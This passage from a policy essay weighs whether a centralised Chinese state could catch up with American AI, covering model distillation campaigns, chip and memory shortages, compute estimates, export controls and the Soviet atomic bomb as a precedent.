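The larger student models came fairly close to the teacher model's performance, but the smallest fell far short. Epoch's Anson Ho calculates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Because of that difference, he is wary of generalising from single tests, but he tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills. This is compatible with IFP's factor of four.

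Ho's estimate is rough too. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers used other techniques alongside distillation, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in that case. A student model can also do well on the tests its developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, adds that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and don't always improve the student.

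Other estimates are a little lower than IFP's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper puts the current gap at three to six months, so distillation may be shortening it by almost that much.

IFP's estimate of 6.5 months counts only distillation, so ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more. This is plausible, but hard to fit with the newsletter's other figures. ChinaTalk puts the true lag, including unreleased models, at about nine months. Adding more than 6.5 months gives a lag of over 15 months without drafting, which is longer than compute alone implies and longer than the 13 to 14 months in the newsletter's summary. The total could still be right if American laboratories also use each chip more effectively than Chinese ones do.

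The larger uncertainty is the compute ratio. IFP's rule gives a lag of about ten months at 9 to 1, Parrack's figure for the two countries as a whole, and drafting would have to explain only three or four months. At 3.5 to 1, his figure for a pair of leading laboratories, the rule gives about six months, and drafting has nothing to explain. The case for a large drafting effect therefore depends on Chinese laboratories being as short of compute as IFP thinks. Three to seven months seems a fair range for distillation.

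### Could efficiency explain it instead?

A different explanation is that scarcity forces Chinese laboratories to get more out of their chips. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory models need to run, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute. Ho grants that scarcity may push a laboratory to try risky ideas that save compute, while a richer one keeps to proven methods because a failed training run would cost it so much.

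But he doubts that poorer laboratories find such improvements faster overall. Testing ideas takes compute, and most of the compute that AI laboratories buy goes on experiments. Some inventions also help richer laboratories more because they save more compute the larger the model is. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. American companies can also pay more for talent. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. American laboratories can also use the good ideas that Chinese ones publish.

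This is a good argument that Chinese efficiency doesn't explain the whole difference, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs are mostly copying. Ho himself reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything they needed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds genuine innovation in Chinese labs' papers and technical reports, and says that distillation can improve a model only so much.

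The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models give a model a very good start at reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to them would not slow that progress much. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likewise told DW, the German broadcaster, that Moonshot's Kimi owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

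The timing of China's progress gives these sceptics some support. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, estimates from Epoch's data that the gap was narrowest in January 2025, at about three points on the capabilities index, and had grown to about nine points by November. The largest known distillation campaigns came in 2026. But earlier ones may have gone unnoticed, and the index doesn't distinguish Chinese engineering from copied skill.

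### The campaigns of 2026

Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence in February 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

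Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September it put the total at more than 151 million over three months for Alibaba, and more than 180 million over five months for five Chinese companies. The reporting periods may overlap, so these figures can't be added.

Even the February figures represent a useful amount of data. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude. About four billion are enough to distil R1. Much of the activity targeted agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. ChinaTalk thinks this is where China has benefited most from following the United States and where the gap between them is smallest. Agentic coding matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software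 work.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI sided with the US companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and claim that it significantly shortens development and reduces costs. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

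The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. They say the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China rejected the "unfounded accusations" and called distillation a common technique in the industry. The commerce ministry countered that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Beijing is right that the technique is common, and American developers openly use it on their own models and on open ones. The agencies object to covert, large-scale use that breaks the American companies' terms of service.

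The American labs have a commercial interest in these accusations, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. SCSP shares the concern but cautions that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts. The counts also don't measure how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much they did before adding restrictions.

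### Have American laboratories stopped it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. According to Hindustan Times, the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously, though it also stands to gain from weaker competitors.

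These figures measure attempts to collect data, and cutting the data by 90 percent would not necessarily reduce the benefit by as much. A tenth of 100 billion tokens would still be more than twice what it takes to distil R1. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk expects hiding a model's reasoning to protect coding less well than mathematics, because customers have to see the code they are paying for.

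The lag did grow in the autumn, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the new obstacles. But Washington was making it harder to rent chips abroad at the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. American companies also released stronger models. We therefore can't tell from the lag at the end of 2026 how much the defences achieved. If the defences hold through 2027 while China's access to chips stays about the same, the lag will be a much better test of IFP's estimate.

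### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imperfect copy. A thief could also take models that a company has never released, but would still need chips to run them and to develop their successors.

If China stole the best American model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero. But if its laboratories then advanced at half the American pace, as Parrack's compute figures imply, the lag would be back to six months a year later. China would have to keep stealing to stay level. Stolen research methods might help for longer, because a laboratory can apply them to its next model too.

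RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of how to prevent such a theft, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and proposed five levels of security. The highest level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that protection against such attackers would take much more investment over several years.

Since then AI has become much better at finding the software flaws that thieves rely on. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Attackers with such a model would benefit just as much as defenders. The motive for theft has probably grown too, because American laboratories now keep some of their best models from the public, and each obstacle to distillation makes stolen weights more valuable by comparison. The American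 agencies' accusations of September 2026 concern model outputs, not stolen weights.

### Why drafting does not lead to overtaking

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one report, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. But the Chinese outlet LatePost, which AI Under Heaven cites, paraphrased him as saying that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap and would find it difficult to surpass the leader. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point in 2024, warning that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

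A simple model shows why drafting can hold a lag steady without closing it. Let $r_0$ be the catch-up ratio that a follower would achieve with its own resources, and suppose that drafting adds an amount proportional to the lag $G$, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The catch-up ratio is then $r = r_0 + kG$, where $k$ measures how useful drafting is. The lag stops changing when $r = 1$, which happens at

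$$G^* = \frac{1 - r_0}{k}$$

With Parrack's ratio of 0.5 from compute alone and a steady lag of seven months, $k$ is about 0.07. The table illustrates what would happen if one of these numbers changed, though the real relationship is unlikely to be a straight line.

| Change | $r_0$ | Where the lag settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 7 months |
| Drafting becomes half as useful | 0.5 | 14 months |
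| Drafting stops | 0.5 | never, as it grows by six months a year |
| Three Chinese laboratories merge | 0.9 | about 1.4 months |
| China's own pace exceeds America's | above 1 | China takes the lead |

In this model, the merger would need more than a year to halve the lag. However much China copied, it would take the lead only if its own pace exceeded America's. Ho reaches the same conclusion without a formula. He considers three ways for a laboratory to make up for a lack of compute, and only innovating faster itself could let it overtake the leader.

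Following can still indirectly help a country overtake. A laboratory that saves money by copying can spend it on original research, and one that is two months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead than one that is a year behind. If Washington cuts off distillation, it could inadvertently help Chinese laboratories by making them invest in their own methods. But they would have fewer chips than the Americans, so they would probably fall further behind in the short run.

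### Would a democratic follower have the same advantages?

Most of these advantages would go to any follower. American laboratories also rushed to copy o1, and they read Chinese papers. mtslive's *America First* notes that techniques from Chinese laboratories have become central to the design of American models. Chinese companies also build on each other's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports an unverified claim from people at Chinese laboratories that Kimi 2.5 and GLM 5 were built on DeepSeek's open models. One of them described a view that waiting for DeepSeek's next release could achieve more than months of experiments. If this is right, a government merger would add less than it seems to, because the companies already share some of their most expensive work.

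Espionage depends more on the regime. Democracies spy too, but a state that controls its companies can more easily pass them what its spies find, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb project. Such a state can also shield its companies from foreign lawsuits. Neither power helps much with distillation, which Chinese companies have managed by themselves.

The leading country's openness also matters. American companies sell their best models to the public, publish some of their research and hire people from all over the world, including China. An authoritarian state in the lead could order its laboratories to do none of this, which might make it harder to follow. So far, however, Chinese companies have given away more of their models than American companies, and anyone in a democracy can download and study them.

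## What holds a centralised state back?

China would need much more computing power to overtake the United States without relying on American work. The Chinese government can make companies share the AI chips they already have, but it has far less control over how many more they can get.

### Why China cannot make enough advanced chips

China struggles to make two parts of an AI chip, the logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die, a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, does the calculations. HBM sits next to it, storing data and delivering it fast enough to keep the logic die busy.

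Chipmakers print transistors with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls stop it from selling them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

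China can't yet mass-produce the older machines either. 田's Taiwanese article *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* reports that a Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced DUV machine, but analysts expect it to take several years to match ASML's production.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. South Korean companies supplied the HBM in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, but the US had restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that only 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will probably use a slower but more plentiful kind of memory, and the remaining chips will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

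Many of the logic dies in the 910C also came from abroad, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's new Ascend 950 relies much more on China's SMIC, and its logic dies are about 40 percent smaller, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 950 calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Anthropic's *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, made the forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. He took the performance of each company's chips from its public plans and multiplied it by the number of chips he expected the company to make.

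The 4 and 2 percent are McGuire's high estimates, although Anthropic presents them as the finding of the analysis. They assume that Huawei makes twice as many chips as in his median case. Huawei's share falls even though its output doubles, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in 2025.

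| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | just under 4% | not given |

Epoch's estimate is newer and starts from the supply of memory, so it is a useful check on McGuire's. It suggests that Huawei has done better than McGuire's median case, but even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share is only 6 percent. Comparing only these two companies also makes China's position look stronger than it is. According to McGuire, Google's own AI chips would add about a third to Nvidia's computing power for 2025, while chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, would add about an eighth to Huawei's.

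Some other figures look much better for China because they count chips rather than computing power. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million advanced AI chips in 2026, about 13 percent of the world total. But Epoch estimates that a Huawei chip provides about a seventh as much computing power as an Nvidia chip. If that ratio held for all Chinese and foreign chips, 13 percent of the chips would provide about 2 percent of the computing power.

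Huawei is also gaining on Nvidia within China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), Huawei had 28 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 to Nvidia's 34 percent, and Nvidia's shipments there had fallen by 44 percent in a year. But Washington keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei could win the whole market there and still fall further behind in computing power.

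Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He has an incentive to say this because he wants permission to sell more chips there. The production estimates are much better evidence of how far behind China is.

Huawei is trying to catch up by linking chips into larger systems and improving its chips faster. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in early rather than late 2027, and that Huawei will soon be able to connect 100,000 chips in a cluster. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

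More memory would help Huawei, but not enough to catch Nvidia this decade. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. By then the bottleneck would be shifting from memory to Huawei's weaker logic dies. Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically to get around its lack of EUV machines, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one.

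### Could export controls backfire?

Critics think the controls give China a reason to build a better chip industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the United States should sell China highly capable chips, though not its best, to weaken that incentive. Brookings' *Ball game's over* adds that extending the controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies.

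Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. That is true, but the controls also changed what Chinese companies buy. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia had 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls. Chinese companies then had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and less mature software. Now many of them have to, so Huawei gets their money and can learn from their experience with its chips.

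The controls therefore probably limit China's computing power now but help its chip industry in the long run. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that they can at best slow China down. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. A delay of a few years would matter a great deal if the decisive advances in AI come before 2030, and much less if they come later.

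### Smuggled and rented chips

China has much more computing power than its factories could provide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
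| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A second ChinaTalk author independently reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing power Chinese models need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips that Chinese companies own. Without rented and smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 7 percent, fairly close to Epoch AI's figure.

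Less than a third of the total comes from Chinese companies' own chips, and some of those aren't really Chinese-made. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million logic dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 solely on news that American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

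Renting is easier because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to the Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. According to ChinaTalk, rented chips are probably of little use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That seems wrong, because training needs fast connections between the chips, which can all be in the same building even if the researchers are far away.

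Rented chips would be unreliable for a national project, though. Beijing can order ByteDance to hand over its rental contracts, but it can't make a data-centre operator in Malaysia honour them, and declaring the project openly would give Washington a strong reason to cut off access. Without rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of those worldwide. The three-laboratory merger considered earlier, which might have halved China's lag, would need 13 to 17 percent of the world total.

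Washington could also make China's shortage much less severe. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double ChinaTalk's total. But Nvidia shipped only 678,000 AI chips of all kinds to China in the first half of 2026.

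### Does China's electricity make up for its chips?

China has far more spare electricity than the United States. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He also said that China's reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, is 80 to 100 percent, while American regional grids typically have about 15 percent. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but the difference is still very large.

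Cheap, plentiful power lets China use inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of them into one system that draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An American company might find that much power too expensive or impossible to get.

But China has too few chips to make much use of this advantage. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts. Even if Huawei's chips needed five times as much power for the same work, all the chips it makes in 2026 would need only about three gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

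Power is a more serious problem for the United States than for China. At the H100's efficiency, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 16 gigawatts, excluding cooling. Newer chips are more efficient and many will go to other countries, but the United States added less than 40 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024. If chips became plentiful in both countries, China could bring them into use faster.

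### Does tighter control drive out competence?

Even with enough chips, someone would have to decide which ideas to try. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that centralised states make such decisions badly. He starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack the local knowledge they would need. Planners can organise work that people already understand, but when nobody knows which approach will succeed, progress depends on many people trying different ones.

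Frey thinks China is becoming worse at this. Licences, credit and government contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and anti-corruption campaigns have made loyalty a condition of survival. Provinces used to test different policies, but their officials now chase crude targets such as the number of patents, which leads companies to file many worthless ones. The most innovative firms, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections, and they have little legal protection if the government turns against them.

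DeepSeek is a good example, but it doesn't prove that political ties make firms less innovative. Officials may pay less attention to small, unusual companies until they succeed. If so, the real test is whether DeepSeek stays innovative now that the government knows how valuable it is.

Frey's historical cases also support the centralisers to some extent. Japan and Western Europe grew quickly after the Second World War with a lot of coordination between governments, banks and large firms. They stalled when the most important innovations moved into software, where they had no leader to follow. Soviet computing is another of his examples. On this evidence, coordination can help a country catch up but hurts it once it has to lead. That harm took decades to appear, whereas an emergency AI project might last only two or three years.

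Frey's technical evidence is now out of date. He argued that making language models larger would not be enough, because they scored only about 5 percent on the ARC reasoning test after growing 10,000-fold. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the test's original version. That model didn't improve through size alone, so new ideas still mattered. But the leading laboratories found those ideas while spending enormous sums on computing power, which makes small, independent experiments look less important than Frey suggests.

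China's state investment in chips gives his argument some support. The government launched the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, in 2014. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the head of the fund, and several of his associates. Zhao Weiguo, who had run the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. Local governments made expensive mistakes too. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip factory with a planned budget of more than 100 billion yuan, shut down in 2021 without selling any chips.

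These scandals show that a lot of money went to the wrong people, but they don't explain China's shortage of advanced chips. The Big Fund also invested in SMIC, which makes chips that few other companies can match. Even if the fund's managers had all been honest, China would still have had to reproduce EUV machines, which only one company has ever built.

Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips are a more direct example of central control slowing AI laboratories. Chinese companies need government approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington lets them buy. McGuire thinks the government's earlier refusal to let in one such chip, the H20, was probably a negotiating tactic. Beijing also wants customers for Huawei. Either way, it was willing to leave its laboratories short of chips to pursue another goal.

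### Evidence that state contracts help

The best evidence against Frey comes from China's facial-recognition industry. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Working for an agency could give a company access to government surveillance video. The researchers estimated the amount of video from the agency's capacity to collect it.

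They then compared what companies produced after winning data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Any government contract brings money and prestige, so comparing companies with and without contracts would not have isolated the effect of data. Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-scarce ones. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), explains that a company can use the same data for government and commercial products.

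A companion study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether AI and authoritarian rule strengthen each other. It combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, authorities bought more facial-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more, for both government and commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that China could sustain AI innovation without loosening political control.

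These results are hard to reconcile with the view that working for an authoritarian state generally stifles innovation, but they fit a narrower version of Frey's argument more easily. The police knew what they wanted, the basic technology already existed, and private companies competed to supply it. Many of the purchases were also responses to local events. The studies therefore show that a repressive state can be a useful customer, but not that it could run a single national laboratory well.

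The data effect probably wouldn't carry over in full to frontier models, since surveillance video is of little use for training language models. The studies also measured companies' software output, and a company can release many products without getting closer to the frontier. The contracts they examined date from before ChatGPT, when computing power was much less of a constraint.

A better equivalent for frontier models would be records of how people work. If Beijing gave its laboratories access to the code, documents and decisions of ministries and state-owned companies, the laboratories could use these records to train AI agents for office work. Government contracts could also provide steady income for companies that earn far less than their American rivals. Both would help, but neither would produce more chips. According to the 2021 version of the data study, demand for surveillance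 can also divert resources from other uses. With chips scarce, those running surveillance systems would be unavailable for research.

### What holds democracies back?

American laboratories have more chips than Chinese ones but are less free to build, because permits and lawsuits can delay data centres and the power plants they need. These delays matter more as laboratories have more chips to power. But the right to sue also protects a successful laboratory from the kind of political pressure that Frey describes in China.

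Competing firms split America's chips, researchers and money between them. This hurts the United States less than it would hurt China because, according to Epoch AI, each of the largest American cloud companies owns more AI computing power than all Chinese companies combined. Several American laboratories can therefore try different approaches at full scale.

Frey warns that large American firms are weakening this system. They lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, buy stakes in promising start-ups and use non-compete clauses to stop employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere. Non-compete clauses are less of a problem for AI, because California, where most leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce them.

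Democracies also struggle to keep a policy in place. The first American controls, in October 2022, let Nvidia design slightly weaker chips for China. Washington banned those chips a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought well over 200,000. It stopped sales of the still weaker H20 in April 2025, then announced in December that it would allow the much stronger H200. Six days before that announcement, Chhabra had warned the Senate against allowing H200 sales.

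Enforcement is weak too. The AI Futures Project notes that the agency responsible for the controls has a budget of only about $200 million. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to American chips, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Both parties broadly support the controls, so loopholes and delay may shorten the American lead more than any change of government would.

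### What could an order from the top change in months?

Beijing could remove some of these obstacles quickly, but not the most important ones.

| Obstacle | What Beijing could do within months | What it could not change in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips divided among companies | Pool those inside China | The total, about 9 percent of the world's computing power |
| Limits on importing Nvidia chips | Approve purchases | Which chips Washington allows Nvidia to sell |
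| Dependence on rented chips | Take over Chinese companies' contracts | Foreign owners' decisions and American law |
| Shortage of HBM | Give AI first claim on China's supply, and smuggle more | The capacity of its memory factories |
| Lack of EUV machines | Spend more on development | The years needed to build and perfect them |
| Too little useful state data | Open government and company records to laboratories | How much those records would improve frontier models |

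More money wouldn't help China close the AI lag much faster. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips. A large government grant would let one Chinese laboratory outbid another for the same chips.

China would also have to act soon, because its share of the world's computing power is falling. Epoch expects Huawei to add about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to add 23 million. Even if China keeps some access to Nvidia's chips, a national project started in 2028 would probably control a smaller share than one started now.

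Political pressure on researchers is harder to place in the table. The government could promise tomorrow to leave its best laboratories alone, and a leader who badly wanted powerful AI might mean it. But researchers and founders have seen the government turn on successful companies before, and they have no independent courts to enforce the promise. A merger by decree would make it even harder to believe.

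## What does the Soviet atomic bomb show about catching up?

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of an authoritarian state catching up because its leaders ordered it to. The United States tested the world's first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. The war had devastated the Soviet economy, and most American experts had expected the Soviet bomb to take longer.

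### A small project until Hiroshima

For most of the Second World War, the Soviet Union put little effort into building an atomic bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) reports that the Soviet nuclear programme began in 1939 but lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941. In September 1942 Joseph Stalin's war cabinet, the State Committee of Defence, told Soviet scientists to resume their research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Even in 1943 the project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, employed 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

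Soviet leaders had good information about their allies' work on the bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent them a summary of Britain's research. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, later worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, and told Moscow when the first test would take place. But Lavrentii Beria, head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make his country waste money. This account comes from Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a history of the Soviet project by David Holloway of Stanford University.

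The Americans had been slow too. For about three years, a badly run, underfunded committee handled their research. When Britain sent a report explaining how to make a bomb, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Serious work began only in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got top priority. Over the next three years, the government spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

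### What Stalin's order changed

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order of the State Defense Committee, the Soviet war cabinet, that put Beria in charge of building an atomic bomb. Beria's new committee had ten days to propose which laboratories and factories it should take over. It had its own account at the state bank, and no other organisation could interfere with its work or ask about it without permission. Beria also took control of all Soviet spying abroad on atomic weapons.

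Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. In his notes of a January 1946 meeting, Kurchatov wrote that Stalin wanted the work done on "a Russian scale", regardless of cost. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) let builders start on a new weapons laboratory without approved plans or cost estimates. It also raised salaries there by 75 to 100 percent and required a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948, a deadline the project missed by 20 months.

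Uranium was the biggest obstacle for the Soviets. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an article in Asterisk magazine, that the United States and Britain had quietly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply. They also restricted exports of equipment for processing it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) adds that Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the Americans had ore that was at least half uranium.

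The Soviets got around this partly by taking uranium from defeated Germany, which Kurchatov thought brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. They also used forced labour. In 1950 the CIA estimated that up to 460,000 people were working on the bomb. Holloway, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, writes that the Soviet system proved "able to mobilize resources on a massive scale", but that it did immense harm to the hundreds of thousands of prisoners who worked in the uranium mines and elsewhere.

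German specialists helped too. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the Nazis, ran a team that made it for the Soviets at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The CIA later judged that the Germans there had probably sped up Soviet production of the metal by 6 to 12 months. Pavel Oleynikov, who worked at one of Russia's nuclear weapons centres, concluded that the Soviets could have built a bomb without German help but that the help sped up their work, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

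Most of the Soviet Union's four-year lag came from starting late. Serious work began in September 1942 in the United States and in August 1945 in the Soviet Union, about 35 months later. The Americans then needed about 34 months to test a bomb and the Soviets 48, so slower work added only 14 months to the lag.

Central control got the Soviet project moving within two weeks of Hiroshima, but it had also allowed a few sceptical men to hold the project back for years. While German armies were deep inside the country, Stalin might not have been able to spare much for a bomb anyway. But his spies had told him what the Americans were doing, and he didn't prepare for a larger effort even as the war was ending.

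The Soviets took longer than the Americans to build a bomb, even though they had stolen designs and knew that a bomb would work. Gordin notes that no country has ever built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. A democracy ran that project, but a general directed it in secret, and at its peak it cost about 0.4 percent of America's national income. It is therefore better evidence for central control than for authoritarian government.

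### What American experts predicted

Few people in the West expected a Soviet bomb by 1949. The first five forecasts in the table come from Gordin's article and the last two from Steury, a CIA historian.

| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | about 2 years too late |
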